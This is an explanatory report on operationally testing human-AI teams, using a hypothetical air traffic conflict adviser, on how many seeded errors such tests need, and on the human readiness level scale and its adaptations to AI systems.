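Representative users are test participants with the same range of skill and experience as the people who will use the system. Military testers define operational testing as measuring whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The Pentagon guide warns against "golden crews", exceptionally capable participants who make a system seem to perform better than it will with ordinary staff.

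In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists did far worse than the most experienced when the suggested rating was wrong. A hospital that tested only its senior radiologists would have greatly overestimated how well the others handle wrong suggestions.

Testers can unintentionally select a golden crew, whose members are likely to do better with the system than typical controllers would. Controllers who helped design the adviser know its weak points, and people who volunteer for a trial often like new technology. It is safer to draw names from the roster within bands of experience, and to give participants only the training that every controller will get. If four of twelve participants are newly qualified, they may be enough to reveal a serious problem among newly qualified controllers, but they are too few to show how common it is.

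The setting has to be representative too. The National Academies committee describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers learned why only when they studied it there.

### Building scenarios in which the AI fails

Most scenarios should contain ordinary traffic and good advice. The rest should cover the different ways the adviser could fail.

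| Failure | What the testers arrange | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly wrong proposal | A turn towards a third aircraft on the radar | Whether controllers check the radar |
| Wrong proposal with a hidden cause | A permitted climb that nobody entered | Whether they compare assumed and actual heights |
| Missed conflict | Two aircraft converge without an alert | Whether they still scan for themselves |
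| Old data | Proposals based on radar data a minute old | Whether they notice that they must take over |
| Shutdown | The adviser stops during busy traffic | How long they take to recover the full picture |
| Two alerts at once | One of the two proposals is wrong | Whether they use the drilled response |

The mix of errors can greatly change the result. As in the emissions experiment, people may catch most swapped digits but few errors that take expert knowledge to spot. If the testers seed mainly obvious mistakes, controllers will look better at catching errors than they are. Errors from the adviser's own records are more realistic than invented ones, although a new system will have few records.

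AI systems also fail in conditions where a person would not expect trouble. The National Academies committee calls these conditions blind spots and mentions a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light. The committee found that the Pentagon's usual sequence of tests did not explicitly check for blind spots. Test scenarios cannot cover a failure that nobody has imagined, but the shutdown scenario helps a little because it measures how quickly controllers recover, regardless of the cause.

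Testers can start before the product is finished. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, recommends repeated rounds of testing with continuing feedback from users. It found that Pentagon policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not reflect this approach. For the air traffic adviser, an early round with paper sketches and three controllers might be enough to show that nobody looks at the corner of the display where the assumed heights appear.

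### Comparing the pair with each one alone

Each controller should handle some conflicts alone and others with the adviser. Half the controllers start alone and half with the adviser, so that practice and tiredness do not favour either condition. The testers also swap which conflicts go with which condition and change the aircraft's call signs, because controllers may otherwise remember a solution from an earlier session. In the third condition, the adviser works alone and the simulator carries out every proposal it makes.

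The table of 240 cases can serve as such a comparison if the controllers' first solutions represent what they would have done alone. The second column below shows the results adjusted for an adviser that is wrong in 2% of cases. The adjustment assumes that the conflicts are equally hard and that controllers treat right and wrong proposals as they did in the test.

| Who solves the conflict | Solved in the test, 25% of proposals wrong | Solved in service, 2% wrong |
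|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 83% | 83% |
| Adviser alone | 75% | 98% |
| Both together | 88% | 94% |

The controller and the AI adviser together did better in the test than either did alone, but in service they would do better than the controller alone and worse than the adviser alone. Of every 1,000 conflicts, about 56 would end badly. In 49 of those, the controller would have rejected a good proposal and kept a bad solution, while only about seven would involve a wrong proposal. An employer that focused only on over-reliance would therefore miss the larger problem of controllers rejecting good proposals.

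*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests a further benchmark, the best result achievable by combining the person's own answer with the AI's. In the test, the controller was right in 50 of the 80 cases where the controller and the adviser disagreed and one of them was right. A controller with no other information should therefore have kept their own solution. If 2% of the adviser's proposals were wrong, it would be right in about 91% of such disagreements, and the same controller should switch to its solution. A controller who had learned from the test how far to trust the adviser would trust it too little at that error rate.

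Published experiments can mislead readers in the same way. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86% accuracy, but they selected the reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. Participants who received this advice were 54% accurate, or 56% if they also saw explanations. They beat the AI's 50% in the experiment but fell far short of the 86% it would normally achieve.

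#### What the meta-analyses found

A person and an AI system together often perform better than the person alone but not better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the combinations were 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

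The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible.

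Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most did not involve generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. They found much the same pattern, with combinations 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results could contribute to the second comparison. The other experiments had not measured the AI alone, so they cannot show whether it would have done better without the person.

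The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because other features of those experiments could explain it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the controller does.

These results don't show that air traffic control should do without controllers. The averages cover very different tasks, and individual results varied widely. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. An operator and AI together may be safer than the AI alone if they make more small mistakes but prevent a rare disaster. Testers should therefore compare the worst outcomes separately, which requires measuring the AI alone.

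### How many wrong proposals the test needs

In the 240 cases, 20 of the 60 wrong proposals ended in a loss of separation, which is far too many. If the developer improves the display and the controllers catch every seeded error in a new test, that result still does not show that they will always catch every error.

If controllers really missed 10% of wrong proposals, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials would be 0.9ⁿ. For 29 trials this is 4.7%, so 29 trials without a miss show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 trials, and below 1% takes 299. In general, for a rate p:

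n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (1 − p)

One miss raises the requirement for the 10% limit from 29 trials to 46.

The employer has to combine these limits with the adviser's error rate to see what they mean in practice. If 2% of proposals are wrong and controllers miss 10% of those, one proposal in 500 will be wrong and go unnoticed, or about one every 83 hours at six alerts an hour. Whether that is tolerable depends on what else would keep the aircraft apart.

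The formula assumes independent trials. Twelve controllers with five seeded errors each give 60 trials, which looks like enough for the 5% limit. But a controller who never compares heights will miss every error that depends on them, so one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If answers within a person correlate at 0.2, the effective number of trials is:

60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 33

That is enough to show a rate below 10% but not below 5%. Seeding more errors per controller helps little. Each of the twelve would need to face 236 wrong proposals to raise the effective number to 59, whereas 22 controllers with five each would be enough. The 0.2 is a guess, and the testers cannot check it if the test produces no misses. They have to take a value from earlier studies or check whether their conclusion still holds with a higher one.

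#### Why seeded errors make operators alert

Without seeded errors, the test would take far too long. At a natural error rate of 2%, it would need about 1,450 cases to include 29 errors, which would take roughly 240 hours at six alerts an hour.

But five errors in 20 conflicts is more than twelve times the natural rate. Controllers who notice one or two errors will check more, and they already know they are being watched. The test then measures unusually alert controllers, whereas a controller in service may have stopped checking long before the system makes a wrong proposal.

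The best remedy is to analyse the first error separately. Each controller works through a long run of good proposals and, without warning, gets a bad one. This yields only one trial per person, but trials from different people can be independent. If 29 controllers all caught their first error, that would show that the miss rate under those conditions is below 10%. If only 12 were tested and all caught it, the limit would be about 22%. Later errors are still useful for identifying which kinds controllers miss.

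A long run of forty good proposals also takes nearly seven hours at six alerts an hour, so there will be pressure to speed up the traffic, which changes the workload. Even a full day is short compared with a year of good advice, so the result of a seeded test is better read as the best performance the employer can hope for than as a forecast.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

The employer should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent three years on a project will find almost any result acceptable. For the adviser, the employer might require that no controller miss the first seeded error, that controllers lose separation less often with the adviser than without it, and that they handle two simultaneous alerts at least as well as they do today. Good workload scores should not make up for failing any of these.

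If the adviser fails, the other measures help show what to change. Controllers who could not answer the questions about heights may need a different display. Those who knew the heights but still accepted the proposal probably need practice in rejecting bad advice. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, test results should inform both the system's developers and the people who plan how to use it, so the remedy could also be a lower limit on traffic.

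A pass applies to the version, the training and the conditions in the test. It also provides evidence for the adviser's human readiness level.

### Who can carry out such tests

Good tests need specialists to design them and someone independent to check them. In the US military, the services run their own operational tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the order also ended contractor support, which halted the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the office's main source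 of technical analysis.

Hegseth described many of the office's functions as redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The office also lost two directorates, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

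In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's remaining staff say they have more programmes than before, programmes in fields they do not know well, or both. They believe this makes it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, though GAO did not identify a weapon that had. The services can still test operators and AI together, but the cuts leave fewer people who could notice a golden crew or a set of scenarios without any AI failures.

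The office that issued the guide also has vacant posts for responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. Outsiders also have less to learn from because, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the operational test office had taken all its public reports off its website by August 2026.

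## The human readiness level scale and how a rating is reached

Technology readiness levels (TRLs), which grew out of NASA's space programme, rate technical maturity from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked successfully in real operations. They do not cover whether people can use the system. For example, the air traffic adviser could receive a high TRL after months of predicting conflicts accurately on live radar data, even if no controller had tried to work with it. Salazar, See and colleagues, in *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, point out that a technically mature system may therefore be much less ready for deployment than its TRL suggests. The human readiness level (HRL) scale adds a second rating, also from 1 to 9, for readiness for human use.

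### From a missile to a standard

*Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) gives the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, as an example of the problem. The US Army fielded it at TRL 9, although soldiers had to complete 18 steps to fire it. Its designers had assumed that operators would perform perfectly, and with real operators the chance of destroying the target was 30% lower than intended. Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the human readiness standard, argues that the scale would have exposed the problem before fielding. A test with ordinary soldiers would also have exposed it, but the scale would have given managers a rating that stayed low until someone ran that test.

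Such problems are still found late. O'Hara (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the Pentagon's operational test office listed poor human-system integration among the common problems it found in testing.

Hector Acosta proposed human readiness levels at an aerospace medicine conference in 2010. Eric Phillips turned the idea into a nine-level scale in a master's thesis the same year. The 15 experts who reviewed the scale saw its value but wanted more detail. Mica Endsley promoted it while she was chief scientist of the US Air Force, and a Pentagon working group wrote fuller definitions.

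Sandia National Laboratories then interviewed 26 designers and developers about using the scale in its nuclear weapons work. They liked the concept but preferred adding human questions to the TRL scale over having a separate scale (Austrian, Sawyer and colleagues, 2023, *Systematic Approach to Assessing the Readiness of a Technology*). The eventual standard kept two scales, which makes more work for engineers, but a single combined rating would hide cases where the technology is mature and the way of using it is untested.

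See and Holly Handley, an engineering professor, formed a larger working group in 2019 to finish the scale. The American National Standards Institute approved it in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400-2021, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society offers the 116-page document for free.

### The nine levels

*A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, by Steelman and Handley, gives the published standard's level names, which are shortened below. The evidence comes from HFES's January 2021 draft.

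| HRL | What the team has completed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human performance | Research on likely users' abilities and limits |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines | Errors people make with comparable systems; first choice of performance measures |
| 3 | Requirements that support human performance | Analyses of tasks, training and safety; a rough proof of concept |
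| 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of designs | Results from models and mock-ups |
| 5 | Evaluation of prototypes in simulations of part of the mission | Test report with users from outside the design team |
| 6 | Design demonstrated in a high-fidelity simulation or the actual environment | Objective measures from fully representative users, including in emergencies |
| 7 | Design tested and verified in the operational environment | Results with the final development system; proof that earlier fixes work |
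| 8 | Design tested, verified and approved in mission operations | Results with the production system; remaining problems resolved |
| 9 | Successful use, with systematic monitoring | Records of errors, accidents and training in service |

The names of two levels changed after the draft. Level 6 originally required a design "fully matured as influenced by" analyses and simulations, but the published name requires a demonstration. This is an improvement, because a team could claim that a simulation had influenced almost any design. Level 8 changed from validating "total human-system performance" to verifying the "human systems design". Engineers usually use "verify" for checking a system against its requirements and "validate" for checking that it does the job people need. An adviser could meet every written requirement and still fail in thunderstorms if no requirement covered them, so a buyer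 should ask for both kinds of evidence at level 8. Austrian and colleagues' paper uses the older names, so anyone comparing ratings should check which version the raters used.

#### Representative users by level 5

Early on, developers can test ideas on whoever is available. For the adviser, this might mean showing paper sketches to two of its engineers and a retired controller. A clarification proposed in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Public Comments Sought on HFES Standard* (2023) rules out such convenience samples from level 5 onwards. Working controllers then have to try the adviser, perhaps by handling one simulated conflict at a time. Under the draft, these participants need not fully match the future users until level 6.

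#### High-fidelity testing at level 6

At level 6, representative users work through the full range of scenarios with a functional prototype, in a simulation close to the real system or in the actual environment. For the adviser, these would include missed conflicts, old radar data and a sudden shutdown. They would also include two alerts arriving together, because testing one conflict at a time can't show what happens then. The draft describes this level as a major step, with only minor design changes expected afterwards, so it may be the last good opportunity to rearrange the display.

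#### The operational environment at level 7

The final development version is tested where people will use it, with the real noise, lighting and stress, and with near-final training and procedures. This is difficult in air traffic control because acting on an unapproved adviser's proposals could endanger passengers. The employer could run it beside live traffic without letting controllers act on its proposals. That would show whether controllers can read the display in a busy room, but not whether they would accept a bad turn proposed by the adviser when the decision was theirs. That evidence would have to come from the simulator and, at level 8, from closely supervised operations with the production version.

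#### Monitoring at level 9

A system reaches level 9 only when its intended users operate it successfully and human systems experts keep monitoring how well they do so. The experts can draw on automatic records, interviews, surveys and accident reports. They also assess planned upgrades and changes in users' skills. An employer that installs the adviser and then stops collecting such data has not met the conditions for level 9, even if the aircraft have stayed safely separated so far.

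### Who decides the rating

Under the standard, human systems experts decide the rating. They typically have advanced degrees or certificates in fields such as human factors, safety or psychology. For each level, they answer a list of yes/no questions and record their reasons, and they can skip questions that do not apply. At level 2, for example, they answer whether the team has identified likely errors and misuse. The rating is the last level at which every question gets a yes, according to *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* by Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield. The first four levels have 39 questions, and Austrian and colleagues worked with 100 for the whole scale.

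The adviser could therefore have impressive simulator results and still get a low rating. If nobody had completed the task analysis that level 3 requires, it would be at level 2. The low rating is reasonable because, without a task analysis, the testers could easily have left an important task out of the simulation.

The standard does not explain how to produce the evidence needed to answer the questions. Handley (2025) notes in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard relies on the policies an organisation already has. The draft refers experts to existing HSI standards and handbooks for the methods. Because the scale does not prescribe methods, it can be used for both a helmet and a control room, but adopting it does not give an organisation an HSI programme if it lacks one.

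Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, applied the scale to an autonomous ferry and its onshore control room. The technology had reached TRL 4–5, but the project only partly met the requirements for HRL 1 and 2. The team had done extensive work on human factors but had not documented it systematically or organised it around the scale. Johnsen and Aminoff then added to the existing material to fill the gaps. A low rating can therefore reflect missing work or missing records, and a manager needs to find out which before deciding what to fund.

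Handley and colleagues want the experts to belong to the design and development team. These experts know the system well and can influence it early, but they may have spent years on the project they are rating. The draft requires test users to be independent of the design team from level 5. It would make sense for an outside expert to check the rating too, at least before the system goes into service.

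### When the technology gets ahead

The two scales match one to one, so a technology at TRL 5 should also be at HRL 5. Work on human readiness has to keep pace because engineers make decisions about such things as layout and automation throughout development, and later changes cost more. The draft cites estimates that a modification can cost 60 to 100 times as much once the design is final. These estimates date from the 1990s, and changing a software display may now be much cheaper, although the developer of an air traffic system would still have to retest the display.

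The draft includes a matrix of the risk to a project at each combination of levels. This is the part for projects approaching service:

| | TRL 5 | TRL 6 | TRL 7 | TRL 8 | TRL 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL 4 | Medium | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 5 | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 6 | Low | Low | High | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 7 | Not possible | Not possible | Low | High | Very high |
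| HRL 8 | Not possible | Not possible | Medium | Low | High |
| HRL 9 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Medium | Low |

Suppose the developer has demonstrated a prototype of the adviser in a working control centre, which puts it at TRL 7. Controllers have tried it only in simulations of single conflicts, so it is at HRL 5. In the matrix, this combination is high risk. By TRL 7, the engineering design is essentially frozen. If controllers then cannot cope with two alerts on the current display in the HRL 6 simulation, the developer has to reopen the design, or the employer has to compensate with extra staff or stricter traffic limits.

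The text of the draft implies a different rating. From TRL 6 onwards, it treats a gap of two levels as a very high risk, which would include the adviser. The text and the matrix disagree on three combinations (TRL 6 with HRL 4 or 5, and TRL 7 with HRL 5), apparently because the text applies the stricter rule from TRL 6 and the matrix applies it from HRL 6. Completing HRL 6 would reduce the adviser's risk from very high to high under the text, but the risk would stay high under the matrix. The most demanding simulation would then appear not to reduce the risk, which weakens the incentive to do it. Because these ratings come from a draft, an employer making a real decision should use the matrix in the published standard.

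In a regulated industry, a gap between technical and human readiness can also delay approval. *Implications of Human Reliability Analysis for Human Readiness Levels* (Boring, 2022) gives the example of a new nuclear reactor whose hardware is mature before anybody has worked out how people will operate it. The regulator cannot license the reactor without enough assurance that operators can run it safely.

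Human readiness can safely exceed technology readiness in the early stages, generally by no more than two levels. For example, before the adviser's software works, an experienced controller in the next room could type proposals that appear on the test display as if they came from the adviser. This would be an easy way to try out the display, but the controller would make different mistakes from the software, so HRL 7 requires operational hardware and software.

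### Two meanings of "human readiness"

The scale rates the technology, so an adviser's rating of HRL 5 does not describe how ready its controllers are. In the published standard, HFES defines human readiness as a technology's readiness for its intended users. The draft explicitly excludes operators' current physical or mental readiness. The name is still easy to misread, because military "readiness" often refers to whether people and units are trained, fit and equipped, and some writers use "human readiness" in that sense. A slogan in the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), "human readiness is mission readiness", would fit either meaning.

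A manager who misreads the adviser's HRL 4 rating as a judgement on the staff might book everyone on a training course, but the controllers would still be unable to find the assumed heights on the display. If one of them later missed a bad proposal, an investigator who made the same mistake could treat the low rating as evidence against the controller, when it is really evidence against the decision to put the adviser into service.

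A high rating is not proof that whoever is on duty can use the system. The adviser may have reached HRL 8 in tests with trained controllers who had recently practised rejecting bad proposals. Those tests are weak evidence that a controller who has just returned from six months' leave and missed the training can use it.

Training is the most likely source of confusion because both meanings of readiness involve it. The scale covers whether the training programme prepares representative users for the system, but not whether a particular person has completed the training. An employer therefore needs a rating for the adviser and separate records of which controllers are trained, recently practised and fit for duty.

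### Who uses the scale

The best-documented use of the scale is by the US Army, for handheld software that soldiers use to send and receive requests for artillery fire. Handley and colleagues report that this version had reached HRL 9 while the Army was still fielding it. The Army then began adapting the software for soldiers in vehicles. Because the new version had different hardware, roles and tasks, the Army's HSI team started again at HRL 1, though it could reuse some earlier work.

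The vehicle version had reached HRL 5 when Handley and colleagues wrote their paper. Its latest usability test had found 13 problems, each counted because fewer than 85% of soldiers rated a task as easy. Some soldiers, for example, could not work out how to save a frequently used message as a favourite. The Army's 85% target rests on the expectation that trained soldiers will complete critical tasks at the first attempt 85% of the time. Ease ratings do not measure this directly, since a soldier can find a task easy and still do it wrong.

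Work on using the scale in air traffic control has so far been preparatory. Austrian and colleagues, funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), checked whether the agency's existing process for buying systems could supply answers to the scale's 100 questions. They found a place for 91 of them in the FAA's documents. Of the other nine, six concerned habitability and survivability, which they considered irrelevant to air traffic systems. Two concerned upgrades and operational changes after a system enters service, which they assumed other FAA processes cover. Both questions would have to be answered for an AI adviser that receives regular updates. The study shows that the FAA has somewhere to record the evidence, but not that any project has produced good evidence.

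According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the US defence authorisation act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to review whether it can incorporate the HRL standard into its procedures, and to report the HRL of all major development and acquisition programmes. Georgia Tech's research institute, GTRI (2025), and O'Hara instead describe the act as mandating the scale in all official programmes. The society's narrower account is probably safer to rely on, because the society lobbied for the measure and had little reason to understate it. On that account, a programme could report HRL 3 at TRL 8 and still comply.

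The Pentagon announced on 1 August 2025 that it had adopted the standard. The announcement recommends that the two ratings progress together but does not set a minimum HRL for putting a system into service. In early 2026, See told a conference that she expected the scale to appear in contracts and spread through industry that way, Marjorie Censer reported in Aerospace America. She also said that FAA research was continuing and that NASA had begun to consider how to use the scale. See helped to create the scale, and her remarks suggest interest in it but do not show how many programmes have a rating or have changed a design because of one.

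### What a rating can and cannot show

According to the draft, the scale measures how far a team has completed its human systems activities. The Army's software could be at HRL 5 with 13 known problems because level 5 requires a team to evaluate a prototype and learn from the results, which the Army did. The higher levels are stricter. At level 7, experts have to verify that the system meets its key human performance requirements. But the organisation sets those requirements. If the adviser's employer required controllers to catch only half of all wrong proposals, the adviser could meet that requirement and still be dangerous.

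The levels are also ordinal, which means they rank systems without measuring the distance between them. Moving the adviser from level 4 to 5 might take a month, while moving it from 5 to 6 might take a year. Averaging the ratings of two components would therefore make little sense. The risk matrix has the same problem because it relies on the number of levels between two ratings, although the draft partly allows for this by treating the same gap as more serious late in development. The matrix is useful as a warning, but a gap of two levels is not necessarily twice as dangerous as a gap of one.

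A single number also doesn't show where a problem lies. A framework that Michael O'Neil developed for the US Coast Guard in 2014 instead rates each HSI domain separately, both for its effect on the system's performance and for its progress. This would show a manager that the adviser's display was good but its staffing plan was behind. For AI systems, Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, propose separate technical and social criteria at every level. The HRL scale omits such detail so that senior managers can understand the result quickly, but they can recover some of it by asking which questions were answered "no".

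Two experts may also disagree about whether the evidence justifies answering yes to a question. The working group tested agreement by having members read about a past project and pick the first question on the scale that would have revealed its known problem. Salazar and colleagues describe this test but do not give the results. Even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence that raters agree in practice, because the participants were helping to develop the scale and knew there was a problem to find. Rating a new system from incomplete records is harder than this exercise.

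None of this work has shown that using the scale reduces operators' errors. Austrian and colleagues found 14 retrospective case studies, but no organisation that had used the scale throughout a large acquisition from the start. Handley and colleagues applied it during development and say that it led designers to automate the connection to laser range finders early. But they had no comparable project without the scale, and they acknowledge that its benefits need more research. The draft cites findings that human error plays a part in 60% to 90% of accidents, which is a reason to care about design but doesn't show that the scale improves it.

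Boring has tried to connect HRLs to error rates through human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people will make mistakes. In one such method, a highly complex task multiplies the error rate by five, and a missing or misleading interface multiplies it by fifty. Together they would raise an error rate of one in 1,000 to one in four. The multipliers illustrate how much bad design might matter, but they do not come from comparing systems with low and high HRLs. An employer would still have to measure how many wrong proposals its controllers miss.

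Researchers could test the scale on completed projects. Several experts would independently rate each project from its development records, without knowing how it turned out. The researchers would then check how closely the experts agreed and whether systems with lower ratings later had more operator errors. The Pentagon's new reports could eventually supply ratings for a larger study, but outsiders would struggle to compare those ratings with test results now that the operational test office has taken its public reports offline.

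## How the human readiness scale is adapted to AI systems

A human readiness rating is useful only if the system later behaves as it did when people tested it. Engineers can usually assume this of conventional software, but the assumption is riskier for AI.

An AI system's abilities depend on the data it learned from, as the National Academies pointed out in 2023. An AI system that advises air traffic controllers may handle winter winds badly if it learned from two summers of traffic. The names of the nine human readiness levels (HRLs) refer to users, designs and test conditions, but not to training data.

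It is also hard to find the conditions in which such a system stops working well. Browne and Bailey (2025) observe in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while an AI that recognises targets very well in clear weather may fail in fog. At HRL 6, users are supposed to work through the full range of scenarios, but testers can't know they have covered that range if nobody knows the adviser's weak points. Retraining adds to the problem because it can change the advice that controllers have learned to expect.

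Some AI systems also give different answers to the same question. An adviser that is wrong 2% of the time might fail on the same 2% of conflicts every time, or it might have a 2% chance of failing on any conflict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency score that separates the two cases. The score is (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task. The adviser with fixed failures scores 1, and the one with random failures scores 0.92. With random failures, testers who replayed a conflict ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing no failure, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, though newer models may do better.

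### Two criteria at every level

Yalim and Handley adapt the scale by giving every level a technical criterion, which covers the data and the model, and a human one, which they call "social". The system has to meet both before it moves to the next level. Their example is a machine-learning model that helps maintenance staff decide which jobs to do first. Engineers, technicians and managers have many failure records to read and interpret them differently depending on their experience. The model would score the jobs so that staff could rank them more consistently and with less effort.

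| HRL | Technical criterion | Human criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the records and failure descriptions the model will need | Study the staff's roles, how they interpret records and how well they can use AI tools |
| 4 | Train and tune the model until it meets its performance targets | Have staff rank jobs in simulated scenarios with an early prototype |
| 7 | Test the model on live records and work orders, counting false positives and negatives | Have staff use the final system on site, for routine work and emergencies |
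| 9 | Keep checking performance and audit the model for bias | Review privacy, fairness and transparency |

The level 1 criteria could prevent a lot of wasted work. If technicians usually wrote "replaced pump" without recording what had gone wrong, the model could not learn which pump failures were urgent. The team could redesign the form before training a model. By level 4, the team might learn that staff ignore any score that contradicts the foreman, which accuracy figures would not reveal. Level 7 tests whether the model and the staff still perform well with real records and interruptions.

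The division between the technical and human criteria is less clear at Level 9. Yalim and Handley put bias audits under the technical criterion and fairness under the human one, although bias audits and fairness overlap heavily. They also put the continued monitoring of human performance under the technical criterion. An organisation using the scheme should move this monitoring to the human criterion. Otherwise, a review of privacy and fairness could satisfy the human criterion without anyone checking whether staff still notice bad scores.

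The maintenance case is an illustration of what a team would do at each level, and it gives no accuracy figures, staff numbers or comparison of maintenance before and after. Real maintenance records can be hard to process. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) rated sixteen language-processing tools on FAA maintenance records and put them all at technology readiness level (TRL) 1 or 2 because their accuracy was so low. Current language models would probably do much better, but a project that looks easy in an illustration can still fail its first technical criteria.

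The bigger weakness is that the technical criterion largely repeats the TRL scale, which the human readiness standard was designed to keep separate. If a system must meet both criteria to reach a level, a rating of 5 doesn't show whether the model or the human side prevented a higher rating. Organisations can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the result for each criterion alongside the level.

### The adviser at level 6

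At level 6, Yalim and Handley keep the usual high-fidelity test with representative users and require the team to build the model into the whole system and confirm it works there. They set no pass marks, so the adviser's employer would have to choose its own. The marks and results below are invented.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Proposals for 5,000 recorded conflicts | Error rate below 2%, at 95% confidence | 80 wrong (1.6%): pass |
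| Technical | 200 conflicts, each replayed 20 times | No conflict gets both safe and unsafe proposals | None did: pass |
| Technical | Warnings on the controller's display | 99% arrive at least 120 seconds ahead | 99.4%: pass |
| Human | 30 controllers each get one wrong proposal after a long run of good ones | Nobody sends it to the pilot | 9 sent it: fail |
| Human | Questions about assumed heights when the screen freezes | 80% right | 55% right: fail |
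| Human | Two alerts at once, one run per controller | Both pairs stay apart in all 30 runs | All 30: pass |

The proposal was wrong because of a climb that nobody had entered, and the display showed the assumed height in a corner that few controllers looked at. The adviser therefore meets the technical criterion but not the human one, and it stays at level 5.

If controllers missed 30% of wrong proposals, and 1.6% of proposals were wrong, about one proposal in 210 would be wrong and still reach the pilot. At six alerts an hour, that would be one every 35 hours.

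Moving the assumed height next to the measured one would probably be a cheaper and more reliable fix than improving the model, which the developer might offer to do. Suppose the employer will accept one unnoticed error in 500 proposals. If controllers miss 30% of errors, the model's error rate would have to fall below 0.7%. Controllers could also miss a larger share of errors as they became rarer.

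The employer would then have to repeat the test with different controllers, because each controller can see a wrong proposal for the first time only once. A centre with 100 controllers has enough for three such tests, so it should try new displays on small groups first.

### Other readiness frameworks for AI

Browne and Bailey's framework is for military systems, and Browne is an Air Force test pilot. Instead of adding criteria to nine levels, it has five gates:

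- Alignment: whether the system stays within its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: whether test results support trusting it.
- Governance: whether somebody oversees it, keeps track of versions and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: whether the data cover the conditions of the mission.
- Human readiness: whether users have the training, procedures and understanding to work with it.

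A system should meet a minimum standard at each gate, although leaders may deploy one with a known shortfall if the need is urgent.

Browne and Bailey also abbreviate human readiness level to "HRL", but their HRL mainly rates people, while the HFES scale rates the technology. If all 30 controllers had finished their course, the air traffic adviser might pass Browne and Bailey's human readiness gate, since one of the suggested milestones is the percentage of operators qualified. It would still fail at justified confidence, which includes how well the system performs with people. A careful assessor might also catch the problem at the human readiness gate, because Browne and Bailey ask about the display there.

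The military framework covers the system's goals and oversight more fully than Yalim and Handley do, but it is less precise about what a team should finish at each stage of development. It has no outcome data either. In *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) applied the first version to hypothetical systems and found that those with high TRLs often fell short on the AI criteria. Because the systems were hypothetical, the exercise illustrates how the framework works but not how common such gaps are.

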